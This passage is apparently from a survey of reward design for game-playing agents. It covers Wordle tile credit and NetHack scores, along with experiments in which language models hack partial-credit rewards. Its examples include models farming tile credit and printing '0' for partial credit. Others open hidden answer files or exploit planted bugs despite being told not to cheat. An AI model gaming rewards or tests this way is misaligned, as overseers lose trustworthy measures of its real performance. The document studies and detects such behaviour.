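No two rows leave the player in doubt, so this plan always wins by the third guess.

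Now suppose the designer pays 1 for a win and adds up the tile credit from every guess that does not solve the word. When the player tries the words in turn, each wrong guess has four green tiles and earns 0.8. A win on the first, second or third guess earns 1, 1.8 or 2.6, and a loss earns 2.4. The average is

$$\frac{1 + 1.8 + 2.6 + 5 \times 2.4}{8} = \frac{17.4}{8} \approx 2.18$$

The plan that always wins earns 1 plus the average of the tile credits in the table, counting 0.3 three times:

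$$1 + \frac{0.4 + 3 \times 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3}{8} = 1 + \frac{2.9}{8} \approx 1.36$$

The plan that loses five games in eight earns 60% more reward. The designer would have to set the reward for a win above 2.3 to reverse the ranking.

If tile scores count only for the latest guess, and only in unsolved games, trying the words in turn averages 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 0.8 = 0.875, and starting with FILMS averages 1. The speed bonus widens the gap, to 0.95 against 1.18 if these are the last three of the six guesses.

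The example depends on the player being free to ignore known letters. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and Bertsekas (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle*, describe a hard mode in which every guess must reuse the letters found so far and keep green ones in the same place. Hard mode forbids both FILMS and ENTER, so a player can win at most 3 times in 8. Summed tile credit pushes a player towards reusing known letters even when the rules don't require it.

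### Sum, average, latest or worst

The sum goes wrong because it pays for the same four letters on every guess, although the player found them before the example began. This is the boat's reappearing targets again, with a limit of six guesses. Other ways of combining the credit favour the better plan:

| How tile credit combines | Trying the words in turn | Starting with FILMS |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over guesses | 2.18 | 1.36 |
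| Average over guesses | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Lowest-scoring guess | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Latest guess, if unsolved | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Each figure includes 1 for a win, and the first three rows leave out the solving guess. The average and the minimum are equal for the first plan because each of its wrong guesses scores 0.8.

A designer can also keep the sum but reward only discoveries. *Reward and Exploration Strategies for Solving Wordle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a university course project by White, Cohen and Tsung (2022), tested a reward that counts a letter only the first time it turns a given colour, with green worth twice as much as yellow. With green at 0.2 and yellow at 0.1, trying the words in turn would then earn no tile credit, for an average of 0.375, compared with at least 1.11 for FILMS. A small loophole remains, because a player can earn yellow credit once for a letter that has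 only been green by putting it in the wrong place.

Using the minimum score instead of the sum comes from work on mathematics. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to solve problems step by step, with a second network scoring each step. Summing the scores made the range of possible totals grow with the number of steps. In one example, the opening steps only planned the solution and scored well, but the calculations after them contained mistakes. Training on the sum made the planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely, which taught the model to plan without solving anything.

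Their replacement gives every step the worst score still to come, up to the worst step of all, and nothing after it. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

With the sum, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the model's average test score had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, the score reached 49.3, but at step 270 the model began hacking the reward by giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you.", that the scoring network rated highly. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best score to 53.3.

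Taking the minimum score suits mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, but a Wordle guess with few coloured tiles does not ruin a game. The first guess often has the fewest because the player knows nothing yet, so in many games the minimum would mostly reflect the opening word. Using the minimum would also penalise a game for including FILMS. In the example, the winning plan scores higher on the minimum only because a win earns 1. On tile credit alone, its lowest-scoring guess earns between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the other plan.

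### When a misplaced letter pays

The weights of green and yellow tiles also determine how the score changes when a player moves a known letter out of its correct place. If green scores 0.2 and yellow 0.1, the move lowers the score by 0.1. If the two colours score the same, the move leaves the score unchanged, and if yellow scores more, the move raises it.

The word THING contains all four known letters of the IGHT words, every one in the wrong place. For six of the eight possible answers it gets four yellow tiles and a grey. THIGH and GIRTH use the same letters in much the same way. A player who spends the last three guesses on THING, THIGH and GIRTH cannot win, but compare the average rewards when tile credit adds up and a win earns 1:

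| Credit for green, yellow | Trying the words in turn | Starting with FILMS | THING, THIGH, GIRTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1 | 2.18 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 2.18 | 1.48 | 2.45 |
| 0.15, 0.2 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| 0, 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.23 | 2.20 |

With equal weights, the hopeless plan already earns the most because it can never guess the answer and end the game early, even though misplacing a letter earns nothing extra in itself. In the bottom row, giving credit only for yellow fixes the first fault, since trying the words in turn now earns much less than starting with FILMS. But the hopeless plan earns far more than either.

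Averaging the tile credit instead of adding it puts FILMS first in all four rows. Even in the yellow-only row, FILMS scores 1.15 and the hopeless plan scores 0.73. This ranking again depends on the separate reward for winning, which is larger than any average tile credit in the example.

Putting a known letter in the wrong place can be good play. A player might guess ENTER, with the T misplaced, to find out whether N, R or E is in the word. Even with THING, the player learns whether the answer is NIGHT or TIGHT. But THIGH, played straight after THING, reveals nothing new and earns almost as much credit. Tile credit depends on the colours a guess gets, regardless of what the player already knew.

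### Credit for a shorter list

An alternative is to pay for what a guess rules out. Bhambri and his co-authors use *information gain*, which measures uncertainty in bits. Halving a list of equally likely words gains 1 bit, so getting from eight words to one gains 3. If a guess can produce several patterns of colours, and pattern $j$ has probability $p_j$, the expected gain is

$$\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{1}{p_j}$$

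FIGHT has one chance in eight of being right and otherwise leaves seven words, which comes to 0.54 bits. FILMS has four patterns that each identify one word and a fifth that leaves four, so its expected gain is 4 × 1/8 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2 bits. For these guesses, information and tile credit give opposite rankings:

| Guess | Average tile credit, if it does not solve the word | Expected information, in bits |
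|---|---|---|
| FIGHT | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| THING | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| FILMS | 0.26 | 2.00 |

Choosing guesses by information gain works well over a whole game. With 2,315 possible answers and SALET as the opening word, Bhambri and colleagues report that a player who always picks the most informative guess needs 3.61 guesses on average. The best possible average is 3.42, about 5% lower.

Information gain is still a proxy for winning. When two words remain, guessing one of them gains 1 bit, and so does guessing any other word that tells them apart. Both guesses therefore get the same score, even though only the first can win immediately.

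White and colleagues tested a simpler version, which pays for the fraction of the list that a guess eliminates. If $P_t$ is the list of words still possible after guess $t$, the reward for a guess is

$$\frac{|P_{t-1}| - |P_t|}{|P_{t-1}|} \pm 1$$

with +1 for the right word and −1 for a wrong one. In the IGHT position, starting with FILMS earns an average of 0.56 and trying the words in turn earns −1.23.

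The reward needs a penalty for wrong guesses because adding up the fractions of words eliminated favors slow progress. Cutting eight words to four, then two, then one earns 0.5 three times, or 1.5, whereas cutting eight to one in a single guess earns 0.875. A guess can never eliminate the whole list, so its fraction is always less than 1, and a penalty of 1 makes every extra wrong guess a net loss. Measuring progress in bits avoids this problem because the gain is the change in a score assigned to the list, as in potential-based shaping, so both routes gain exactly 3 bits.

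White and colleagues compared three rewards on a small version of Wordle with 100 words: a sparse reward, credit for newly coloured letters, and credit for elimination. The agent trained on the elimination reward won most often. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 made the agent much worse.

A player can shorten the list of possible words without ever guessing the answer, and White and colleagues' agents often guessed words that earlier clues had ruled out. For the full game, the researchers made winning easier by counting a game as won once only one word remained possible. Even a random player wins about 70% of games by that standard, so an agent can have a high win rate in this version and still be poor at Wordle.

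Mixing the two kinds of credit can produce contradictions. The open-source project *wordle lora rl* trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on a reward that includes the percentage of possible answers eliminated. Unlike tile credit, this reward penalises putting a known green letter back in its place, since that position could test a new letter. But a separate penalty applies when the letter is not in its place. The player therefore loses reward wherever the letter goes, and whether FILMS is worth playing depends on the sizes of the penalties and the bonus. The model sometimes repeated a word such as "Final" without making a guess, because the penalty for that could be lower than the penalty for an actual wrong guess.

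### Testing the weights before training

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested four versions of tile credit on ordinary games before training on them, because a few worked positions can expose a fault but don't show how a reward usually behaves. Two players each played 150 games with the same secret words. One guessed at random, and the other was a language model already trained to solve the puzzle.

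A version had to meet two conditions. The trained player's average credit per guess had to be at least 1.5 times the random player's, a ratio that the post calls *lift*. The average credit in a game also had to correlate with the graded truth score, which is higher for faster solutions, by at least +0.30. (A correlation of +1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.)

| Version | Estimated credit for green, yellow | Lift | Correlation of average credit with graded truth | Result |
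|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth double | 0.2, 0.1 | 2.41 | +0.75 | Pass |
| Equal | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.91 | +0.72 | Pass |
| Yellow worth more | 0.15, 0.2 | 1.72 | +0.67 | Pass |
| Yellow only | 0, 0.2 | 0.79 | −0.16 | Fail |

The post gives the weights only in relative terms, so the values in the table are estimates, assuming a green tile earns 0.2 in the first version. The lifts and the published differences in average credit then imply that a random guess gets about 0.50 green tiles and 0.81 yellow ones, while the trained player's guesses get 1.86 and 0.64. In the third version, the average credit is therefore 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.237 for the random player and 0.15 × 1.86 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.407 for the trained one, which matches the published ratio of 1.72.

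These tile counts also explain the failure in the last row. A good player turns yellow tiles into green ones, so it gets fewer yellows than a player who guesses at random. The trained player earned more yellow-only credit than the random one on just 29% of the secret words. The third version passes comfortably because yellow is worth only a third more than green, so the extra green tiles outweigh the missing yellow ones.

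An earlier run, in which the two players had different secret words, gave lifts of 2.15, 1.76, 1.61 and 0.85. The same versions exceeded the threshold of 1.5, but the third was not far above it and might have fallen below it with a different set of words.

The test used average credit, because a sum favours longer games. The post also reports how the *summed* credit correlated with solving the word:

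| Version | Correlation of summed credit with solving |
|---|---|
| Green worth double | +0.20 |
| Equal | +0.03 |
| Yellow worth more | −0.06 |
| Yellow only | −0.38 |

None of these would reach +0.30. In 150 games, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.1, so the two middle versions give almost no information about whether the player solved the word. Changing the weights from the first version to the third lowered the correlation for average credit by only 0.08, while switching from the average to the sum lowered it by 0.55 in the first version and by 0.73 in the third. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second table counts only whether the player solved the word and the first also takes speed into account, but the gap is large.

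In another sample, 200 games played by the model that training started from, the summed credit in the third version correlated with the number of guesses at +0.47. Two-guess games earned about 1.06 in total, or 0.53 per guess, while six-guess games earned about 2.00, or 0.33 per guess. Longer games therefore scored higher when credit was summed but lower when it was averaged over guesses.

Even a high correlation describes only the games that were played, by a player who was not trying to collect tiles. As with the learned rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, that does not make a reward safe to train on, and the post's author says so. (A correlation can also hide pairs of games that the reward puts in the wrong order, which rank-based measures look for.)

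The author estimated that collecting tiles instead of solving could gain a player about 0.03 per guess with average credit when green was worth double, and about 0.04 when yellow was worth more. With summed credit and the same yellow weighting, a realistic tile collector could earn 3.2 to 3.4 per game, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. Summing credit instead of averaging it therefore raises the gain from playing badly from about 0.04 per guess to about 1.2 per game.

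## Wordle: what language models trained on tile scores did

In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, Jules Roussel trained a small language model on both averaged and summed tile credit. Summing rewards collecting tiles far more than averaging does, so Roussel expected it to produce a hacker. It didn't, and Roussel eventually made hackers by having the model copy a script. One of these hackers solved more games than the model it started from.

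### The model and the test after training

The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has about half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use as chatbots. It chose its guesses from a list of 156 words that included every secret word. The list was short enough for Roussel to calculate the exact probability of each guess.

Before any reinforcement learning, the model copied 24,000 moves by a scripted teacher that favoured words consistent with the clues. Only 2% of these moves were opening guesses, because the teacher opens almost at random when it has no clues, and copying more of its openings would have weakened the model's own preference for useful first words. All the later policies started from this model. One of them, the reference policy, trained with GRPO on a reward mainly for solving. Over 100 groups of eight games, its solve rate rose from 53% to 58%.

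After training, Roussel's test compares the new policy with the starting model, usually over 200 games. The policy counts as a hacker if its average tile credit per guess is higher and its graded truth score is lower, whether the share of games it solves rises or falls.

The starting model's scores differ between evaluations because Roussel changed how the program drew random numbers. The model solved 57.5% of games in one period, 60.5% in the next and 53.0% in the last, so each policy has to be compared with the starting model's score from the same period.

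### Seven runs

Each run trained the starting model with GRPO on a form of tile credit that had passed the check before training. Roussel tried to strengthen the incentive to hack the reward over successive runs, and predicted that each of the last four would produce a model that hacked it.

| Run | Tile credit | Combined by | KL coefficient | Games solved | Graded truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
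| 1 | Green worth double | Average | 0.05 | Not given | Not given |
| 2 | Green worth double | Average | 0.01 | Not given | Not given |
| 3 | Equal | Average | 0.01 | 57.5% → 66.5% | Not given |
| 4 | Yellow worth more | Average | 0.01 | 57.5% → 68.0% | Not given |
| 5 | Green worth double | Sum | 0.01 | 57.5% → 63.5% | 0.269 → 0.308 |
| 6 | Yellow worth more | Sum | 0.01 | 60.5% → 58.0% | 0.297 → 0.287 |
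| 7 | Yellow worth more | Sum | 0 | 60.5% → 60.5% | 0.297 → 0.278 |

None of the final policies met the criteria for hacking. Even in run 4, where a misplaced letter earned more than a correctly placed one, the model became better at solving the puzzles. Over 200 games, chance typically moves the difference between two solve rates by about 5 percentage points, so the improvements in runs 3 and 4 are probably real. The table is not enough to determine which credit improved the model more.

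Run 6 was the first in which Roussel saw what looked like hacking. Between groups 60 and 80, the average game lengthened to 5.38 guesses and then to 6.00, the maximum, while the summed credit rose from 2.21 to 2.75. By group 100, the average game was down to 3.75 guesses and the credit to 1.73. Roussel concludes that the model had temporarily learned to stall.

The apparent stalling may instead have been a hard secret word followed by an easier one. All three averages are multiples of one eighth (43, 48 and 30 guesses over eight games), as they would be if each came from a single GRPO group, whose eight games share a secret word. A hard word that resembles several others could produce long games full of coloured tiles without any change in the policy.

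Run 7 removed the KL penalty, and the result hardly changed. But the test scored runs 6 and 7 on average credit per guess, although both had trained on the sum. A policy that had learned to prolong its games could earn more in total but less per guess, and the test would not have classed it as a hacker. There is weak evidence of this in run 7, which solved exactly as many games as the starting model but whose graded truth fell by 0.019, which means its wins came later. A drop that small could easily be chance.

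### Why farming did not take hold

Roussel attributes the results of the early runs to the small gain from *farming*, which means collecting tile credit at the expense of solving. Farming added at most about 0.04 per guess under averaging, compared with about 1.2 per game under summing.

A better player also earns more tile credit without farming. In a separate experiment, the starting model was trained to copy another 24,000 moves by the solving teacher. Its average yellow-heavy credit rose from about 0.39 to 0.516, and its graded truth more than doubled, to 0.527. The gain in credit was almost as large as any that farming produced, since none of the hackers Roussel later built earned more than 0.527 in credit.

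The estimate of 0.04 may be somewhat low. It assumes that a realistic solver earns 0.461 per guess, but a farming script that Roussel wrote later averaged 0.568 without knowing the secret word. The script still earned only about 0.05 more than the improved solver.

The size of the gain cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so making every reward thirty times larger would not change the advantages. Among the starting model's games, averaging also favoured quick solutions, whereas summing favoured long games.

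Suppose four games in a group are quick wins that earn 1.06 each and the other four run to six guesses and earn 2.00 each. Each long game then has an advantage of +1 and each quick win has −1, even if all the long games end in failure. *The Peril of Preference* (Garg and Venkatesh, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of GRPO with partial credit. The group average is often so low that failed attempts score above it, so training reinforces them. The paper's alternative method sets a minimum quality standard for attempts.

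The runs with summed credit are harder to explain. Roussel had expected the model to learn to stall, because game length and summed credit had a correlation of +0.47. But that correlation was measured across games with different secret words, and hard words may produce both long games and high credit. GRPO compares only games with the same word, which removes that part of the correlation. The model's incentive to stall during training may therefore have been weaker than +0.47 suggests.

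The runs may also have been too short. The reference policy trained on 800 games, and the figures for run 6 also end at group 100. White and colleagues' agent needed about 175,000 games to win 40% of the time in a 100-word version of Wordle, although it had no teacher to start from. A short run would help explain why removing the KL penalty made so little difference. At a coefficient of 0.01, moving from an even choice between two words to a 90% preference for one adds a penalty of less than 0.004.

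Roussel attributes the outcome to a combination of the competent starting model, the KL penalty, GRPO's reliance on the model's own games and, in the early runs, averaging. The runs directly tested only averaging and the KL penalty, and changing either one did not produce a model that hacked the reward. No run started from a weaker player or continued for much longer.

### Hackers copied from a script

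Roussel first tried to train a reward-hacking model by selecting games. The starting model played 12 games for each of 120 secret words, then trained on the three games per word with the most summed credit. These 360 games averaged 5.7 guesses each (2,065 in total), so most of them were long. After this training, the model's average credit fell from 0.391 to 0.365 and its graded truth from 0.253 to 0.172.

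The next attempt used a script designed to farm partial credit. The script had only the clues that any player sees, and it estimated how much credit each word would earn under the yellow-heavy scoring. It subtracted 0.3 from the estimate for any word that could be the answer, since a correct guess would end the game.

The first model trained to copy this script learned to avoid the answer without learning which words earned tiles. It solved only 21% of games, but its tile credit was 0.409, just 0.002 below what the test required. The script chose words at random but favoured those with higher scores, and a *temperature* setting controlled how strongly. Under the usual formula, a word that scores higher by $d$ is $e^{d/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$. At the script's temperature of 0.05, the penalty of 0.3 made a possible answer about 400 times less likely, whereas a typical advantage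 of 0.02 in tile credit made a word only 1.5 times as likely.

Roussel lowered the temperature to 0.01, which raises that 1.5 to about 7. A model trained to imitate 16,000 moves from the new script was the first reward-hacking model to pass the test, and one trained on 4,000 moves hacked the reward less strongly. They solved only 12.5% and 24% of games, respectively, so counting solved games would have exposed both immediately.

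### A result that disappeared

To make a reward hacker that was harder to spot, Roussel had the script farm tile scores for the first four guesses and then try to solve the puzzle. The model that copied this script passed the test. It solved 76.7% of games, far more than the starting model, but its graded truth was 0.051 lower.

But the test had not given the two policies the same secret words. The program used one stream of random numbers to draw the secret words and to choose the guesses. If one policy solved a game in three guesses and the other in five, they used different amounts of the stream and could get different secret words from then on. Roussel fixed this by drawing the list of secret words separately and giving every policy the same list.

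The original policy was lost because the model's weights failed to save to a nearly full storage drive, although the small files did save. Roussel retrained it twice from the same recipe. The new copies differed from the starting model by −0.002 and +0.002 in graded truth, and Roussel withdrew the result.

Judging by the published scores, about two thirds of the correction came from the starting model, whose graded truth fell from about 0.29 in the first comparison to 0.26 in the second. The model itself had not changed, so it had probably drawn easier words the first time. The rest came from the copied policy, whose score rose from 0.241 to 0.258. Roussel calls the original result a case of the winner's curse, in which a result that passes a noisy test is more likely than others to owe its success to luck.

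Pairing the words removes only some of the luck. Each policy still picks its guesses at random, so it can play the same word well once and badly the next time.

### More games solved, but later

A script that farmed for five guesses lowered the copy's graded truth by 0.119, but the copy solved only 52% of games. Roussel then tried a script that farmed for four guesses, mixed farming and solving equally on the fifth, and played to solve on the sixth.

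| Policy | Games solved | Graded truth | Average tile credit | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.0% | 0.245 | 0.390 | 5.01 |
| Reference policy | 58.0% | 0.256 | 0.396 | 4.97 |
| Copy of the mixed script | 64.5% | 0.207 | 0.527 | 5.35 |

The copy solved more games than either of the others, but its true graded score was the lowest. If lost games count as six guesses, the starting model's wins took about 4.1 guesses on average and the copy's about 5.0. Compared game by game, the copy scored lower than the starting model on 35% of the words, the same on 29% and higher on about 36%. It gained a little by turning some losses into late wins, which earn a low graded score, but lost more by turning early wins into late ones.

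If the true objective is only to find the word within six guesses, this policy is not a hacker, because the proxy and real success both rose. It is a hacker only if speed matters enough. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the score is a plain 1 for any win, and the rest is the graded truth. The change from the starting model to the copy is then

$$0.115f - 0.038(1-f)$$

This is positive when $f$ is above about 0.25, so the verdict holds only if the designer puts at least three quarters of the weight on the graded score. Roussel chose that score before building this policy, and so did not adjust the definition to fit the result.

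It is less certain that graded truth fell. The drop of 0.038 is smaller than the 0.051 that disappeared, and the typical chance error is about 0.02, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Roussel reran the recipe and got byte-identical results, but the rerun repeated the same random choices, so it can't show whether the drop was due to chance. The trend across the three scripts is better evidence. Graded truth changed by about zero with four guesses of farming, by −0.038 with four and a half, and by −0.119 with five.

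### Looking for hackers in old games

The test after training requires the new policy to play. Roussel also asked whether records of the reference policy's games were enough to detect a reward-hacking policy. If so, a company could check a new version of a product before any customer used it.

The method, *off-policy evaluation*, reweights old games according to how likely the new policy would have been to play them. The weight of a game is the product, over its guesses, of

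$$\frac{\text{probability that the new policy makes this guess}}{\text{probability that the recorded policy makes it}}$$

This weighted average of the old games' scores estimates the new policy's score. Roussel recorded 2,000 games in which the reference policy chose a random word 15% of the time, so that every word had some chance of appearing.

The weights quickly become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely as the recorded one to make each of six guesses, the weight is 64. The random choices give every word a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or roughly 0.001. If the new policy always makes a guess that the recorded policy makes only at this minimum rate, that guess multiplies the weight by about 1,000.

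The *effective sample size* measures how many of the old games still count. As a fraction of $n$ games with weights $w_i$, the standard formula is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{n \sum w_i^2}$$

The fraction is 1 when all games have equal weight and $1/n$ when a single game has all the weight. Roussel decided in advance to trust an estimate only if this fraction was at least 0.05, or 100 games out of 2,000. A second measure, the share of unfamiliar moves, is the fraction of the new policy's guesses that the reference policy would make only at about the minimum rate.

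| Policy | Compared with the starting model | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy with altered training settings | About the same | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Run 6 | About the same | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Copy of games rich in tiles | Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Copy of more solving lessons | Better on both scores | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Four-guess farmer (withdrawn) | More tile credit, same graded truth | 0.00 | 0.12 |
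| Mild hacker | Hacking | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| First hacker | Hacking | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Copy of the mixed script | Hacking | 0.00 | 0.15 |

For the first three policies, the estimated tile credit was within about 0.015 of what they earned in actual play. The old games alone were enough to show that the third policy had got worse. But a low effective sample size does not prove that a policy is hacking the reward, because the most improved policy also fell below the threshold as a result of playing so differently from the reference policy.

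Roussel found the share of unfamiliar moves more promising, since it was at most 5% for the harmless policies and at least 15% for the hackers. Roussel suggests using it to decide which policies to test first, but warns that a harmless policy whose moves are unusual might not fit the pattern. The withdrawn policy is nearly such an exception. It solved far more games than the starting model with no loss of graded truth, yet 12% of its moves were unfamiliar. Like all the hackers, it had copied a farming script, so the measure may be detecting the script's vocabulary rather than any loss of real success.

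To separate hacking from mere difference, Roussel needed a harmless policy about as far from the reference policy as a hacker was. Making the altered reference policy's choices less random produced a match for one hacker, the copy of the mixed script, with 84% as much variance in its weights. The matched policy was better than harmless, solving 69% of games with a graded truth of 0.347. Roussel could not match the other two hackers, because a policy random enough to be as far from the reference policy as they were could no longer play well.

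Roussel compared the matched pair on six measures, each calculated on 20 batches of 100 old games. Three of them, including the effective sample size, separated the two policies perfectly. But a measure that detects hacking should also correlate with the gap between tile credit and graded truth, and more strongly than with distance from the reference policy. Roussel required the correlation with the gap to be stronger by at least 0.15, and none of the six measures passed. The effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 with the gap, but it needed 0.50 to pass.

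With only 20 batches, the difference between 0.44 and 0.50 means little. A more serious problem, which Roussel acknowledges, is that the estimated gap for the hacker depended on the same unreliable weights. Roussel could tell from the old games that a policy had changed a great deal, but had to let it play to find out whether it was hacking.

### Partial credit in other training runs

These results come from one author, one model and, for most recipes, a single run. The hackers show that a policy can earn more tile credit and solve more games while its graded truth falls, but they don't show that training on tile credit would produce such a policy. All of them exploited the same credit scheme, which gave heavy weight to yellow tiles.

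The choice of model may have made hacking less likely. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems with known exploits, Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized this behavior to new problems much more quickly.

But Qwen models can learn to exploit partial credit when it is easy to get. In *Agnostics* (2025), a project on teaching models to program in many languages, researchers gave Qwen 3 4B a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model often wrote programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0". Its partial credit rose faster than its full credit, and it solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the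 partial reward. Printing "0" takes no skill and earns partial credit on almost any problem, whereas a Wordle player needs to know something about the secret word to keep earning tiles.

Other Wordle projects have also run into exploits, though not always of the tile credit. One is the Gemma-3 model that repeated "Final" instead of guessing. Charbel, in *I Taught a 4B Parameter LLM to Play Wordle on a Mac*, reports stopping this by making an unusable answer the worst outcome of all, at −200. After training, and without having seen any expert games, the model won 16.0% of 150 games from the first guess, up from 4.7%, and 31.3% when it took over partly played games, up from 16.0%. (A hobbyist's note, *my experience training 0.6b qwen model to play wordle* (2026), also describes a model that learned to "cheat and collapse".)

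A designer can avoid tile credit. In *Playpen* (2025), the model earns 1 for solving a Wordle game and 0 otherwise. But if a model wins only 4.7% of its games, as Charbel's did at first, about 68% of groups of eight games contain no win, and the model learns nothing from them.

Rewards can also be given for using the clues well. *putting it all together*, a lesson in an online course, describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was rewarded for its answer format, for using earlier clues and for eliminating words. After this training it solved three of ten test games, up from none. When it was first trained to copy the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, from 35 games, it solved seven. Ten games are too few to say much about the reward, but the improvement with a teacher fits Roussel's experience.

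White and colleagues tried an even simpler reward for using the clues. They gave the agent a list of the words still possible, with a reward of 1 for guessing a word on the list and −1 for any other guess. Added up over a game, this favours stalling, since six guesses from the list earn more than three. Yet with 100 words, the agent won almost every game after this stage of training alone, because each wrong guess shortens the list and repeated guesses from a short list soon hit the answer. With 500 words, only about 60% of its guesses were on the list, and it won about 30% of games. A second stage, which rewarded eliminating words and winning, raised the win rate to about 65%.

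### Wins without planted exploits

All these projects had to measure real success separately from the reward. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, make this easier by planting the exploits themselves, so that a program can record every use. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a simulated file system to TextArena, the collection of text games from which Roussel took Wordle. In its Wordle, one file contains the secret word. Another contains the game's source code, which has a deliberate bug that fills in the other four letters from the answer if the player submits a single letter.

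The benchmark gives each model two scores. The *hack rate* is the share of three-game sessions in which the model uses a planted exploit at least once. The *hack-free win rate* is the share of games the model wins, counting only games in which it uses no exploit. Across 12 models and 21 games, the average hack rate was about 17% and the average hack-free win rate about 52%. Individual models' hack rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 30%, and models with similar hack-free win rates could have very different hack rates.

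In most cases, models used exploits more often as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Telling them not to cheat reduced how often they used exploits but did not stop it entirely. In ten-game sessions of Wordle, a model that had used an exploit once almost always did so again.

The hack-free win rate may overstate how often a model would win if there were no exploits. If a model opens the hidden file mainly when it is stuck, the remaining games are the easier ones. The hack rate may also overstate cheating, because merely opening the file counts as a hack. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open it out of curiosity, although in some of the published reasoning the models describe this as a cheat. The benchmark also tests finished models on planted flaws, so it does not test whether training on partial credit would lead a model to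 find flaws of its own.

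## NetHack and text adventures: game score against finishing the game

A game of Wordle ends within six guesses, so researchers can easily compare an agent's tile credit with the share of words it solves. In NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that draws its maps in text characters, the first recorded win by a language model came in September 2026. Before that, researchers had to judge these agents by how far they got, and they had no wins against which to check their measures of progress.

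### What NetHack's score rewards

To win NetHack, the player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, escape from the dungeon, get through five extremely hard final levels, and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this *ascending*. Death is permanent, and each new game generates a new dungeon, so nobody can win by memorising a route.

Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues made NetHack available for reinforcement learning in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020). They would consider the game solved once an agent won ten times in a row with random characters. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by NetHack's own score in the meantime. The score depends on how deep the hero gets, how many monsters it kills, how much gold it collects and what it learns about potions, scrolls and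 wands. They called it "a sensible proxy for incremental progress", but doubted that training on it would be enough to win. They also warned that experts can win while keeping their score as low as possible.

The score rewards some of these achievements much more than others. NetHack's code adds 50 points for each dungeon level below the first (with much larger bonuses below level 20) and 4 for each experience point that the hero gains by killing monsters. Experience points raise the hero's *experience level*, a measure of strength that is separate from the dungeon level, and reaching experience level 8 takes 1,280 of them. A hero who gets there by killing monsters earns 5,120 points, while one who runs from the first dungeon level to the eleventh earns 500.

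Küttler and colleagues trained some agents on the game score and others on a reward for discovering new parts of the dungeon. When the hero was a monk, both kinds of agent reached almost the same average depth, 5.4 and 5.5 dungeon levels, but the agents rewarded for discovery had lower scores and experience levels. They may not have played worse, because NetHack sends stronger monsters against stronger heroes, and some human players put off gaining experience levels for that reason.

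### A contest decided by the median

The 2021 NetHack Challenge accepted any kind of agent, learned or hand-written. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the organisers ranked agents by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. They defended the score as a tie-breaker on the grounds that high scores usually go with good play. A player needs at least 12,200 points to ascend, but the average score in a sample of 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million.

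A range that wide also makes the score a poor guide to whether a game was won. One in 20 of the contest winner's games as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, scored more than 30,000 points. That is over twice the minimum score for an ascension, yet all of those games were losses. The organisers' rule addressed this by ranking agents on ascensions first, but no agent ascended, so the median score decided the contest.

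Ranking agents by their median score also affected how people designed them. An agent that scored 5,000 in every game would have beaten one that scored 4,900 in 51% of games and 30,000 in the rest, although the second agent's average would have been more than three times as high. Designers therefore had reason to help weak characters survive and to ignore what strong ones might achieve. Hambro and colleagues found that some agents ended a game once they had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time. Others deliberately stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a hero who doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

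The winner was AutoAscend, a hand-written script with a median score of 5,300. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend's general strategy was to stay on the first dungeon level until the hero reached experience level 8, then descend rapidly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) examined 3,402 AutoAscend games and found two patterns. In some games, the hero spent a very long time on the first level and never went much further. In others, it descended quickly, reaching level 11 at the deepest.

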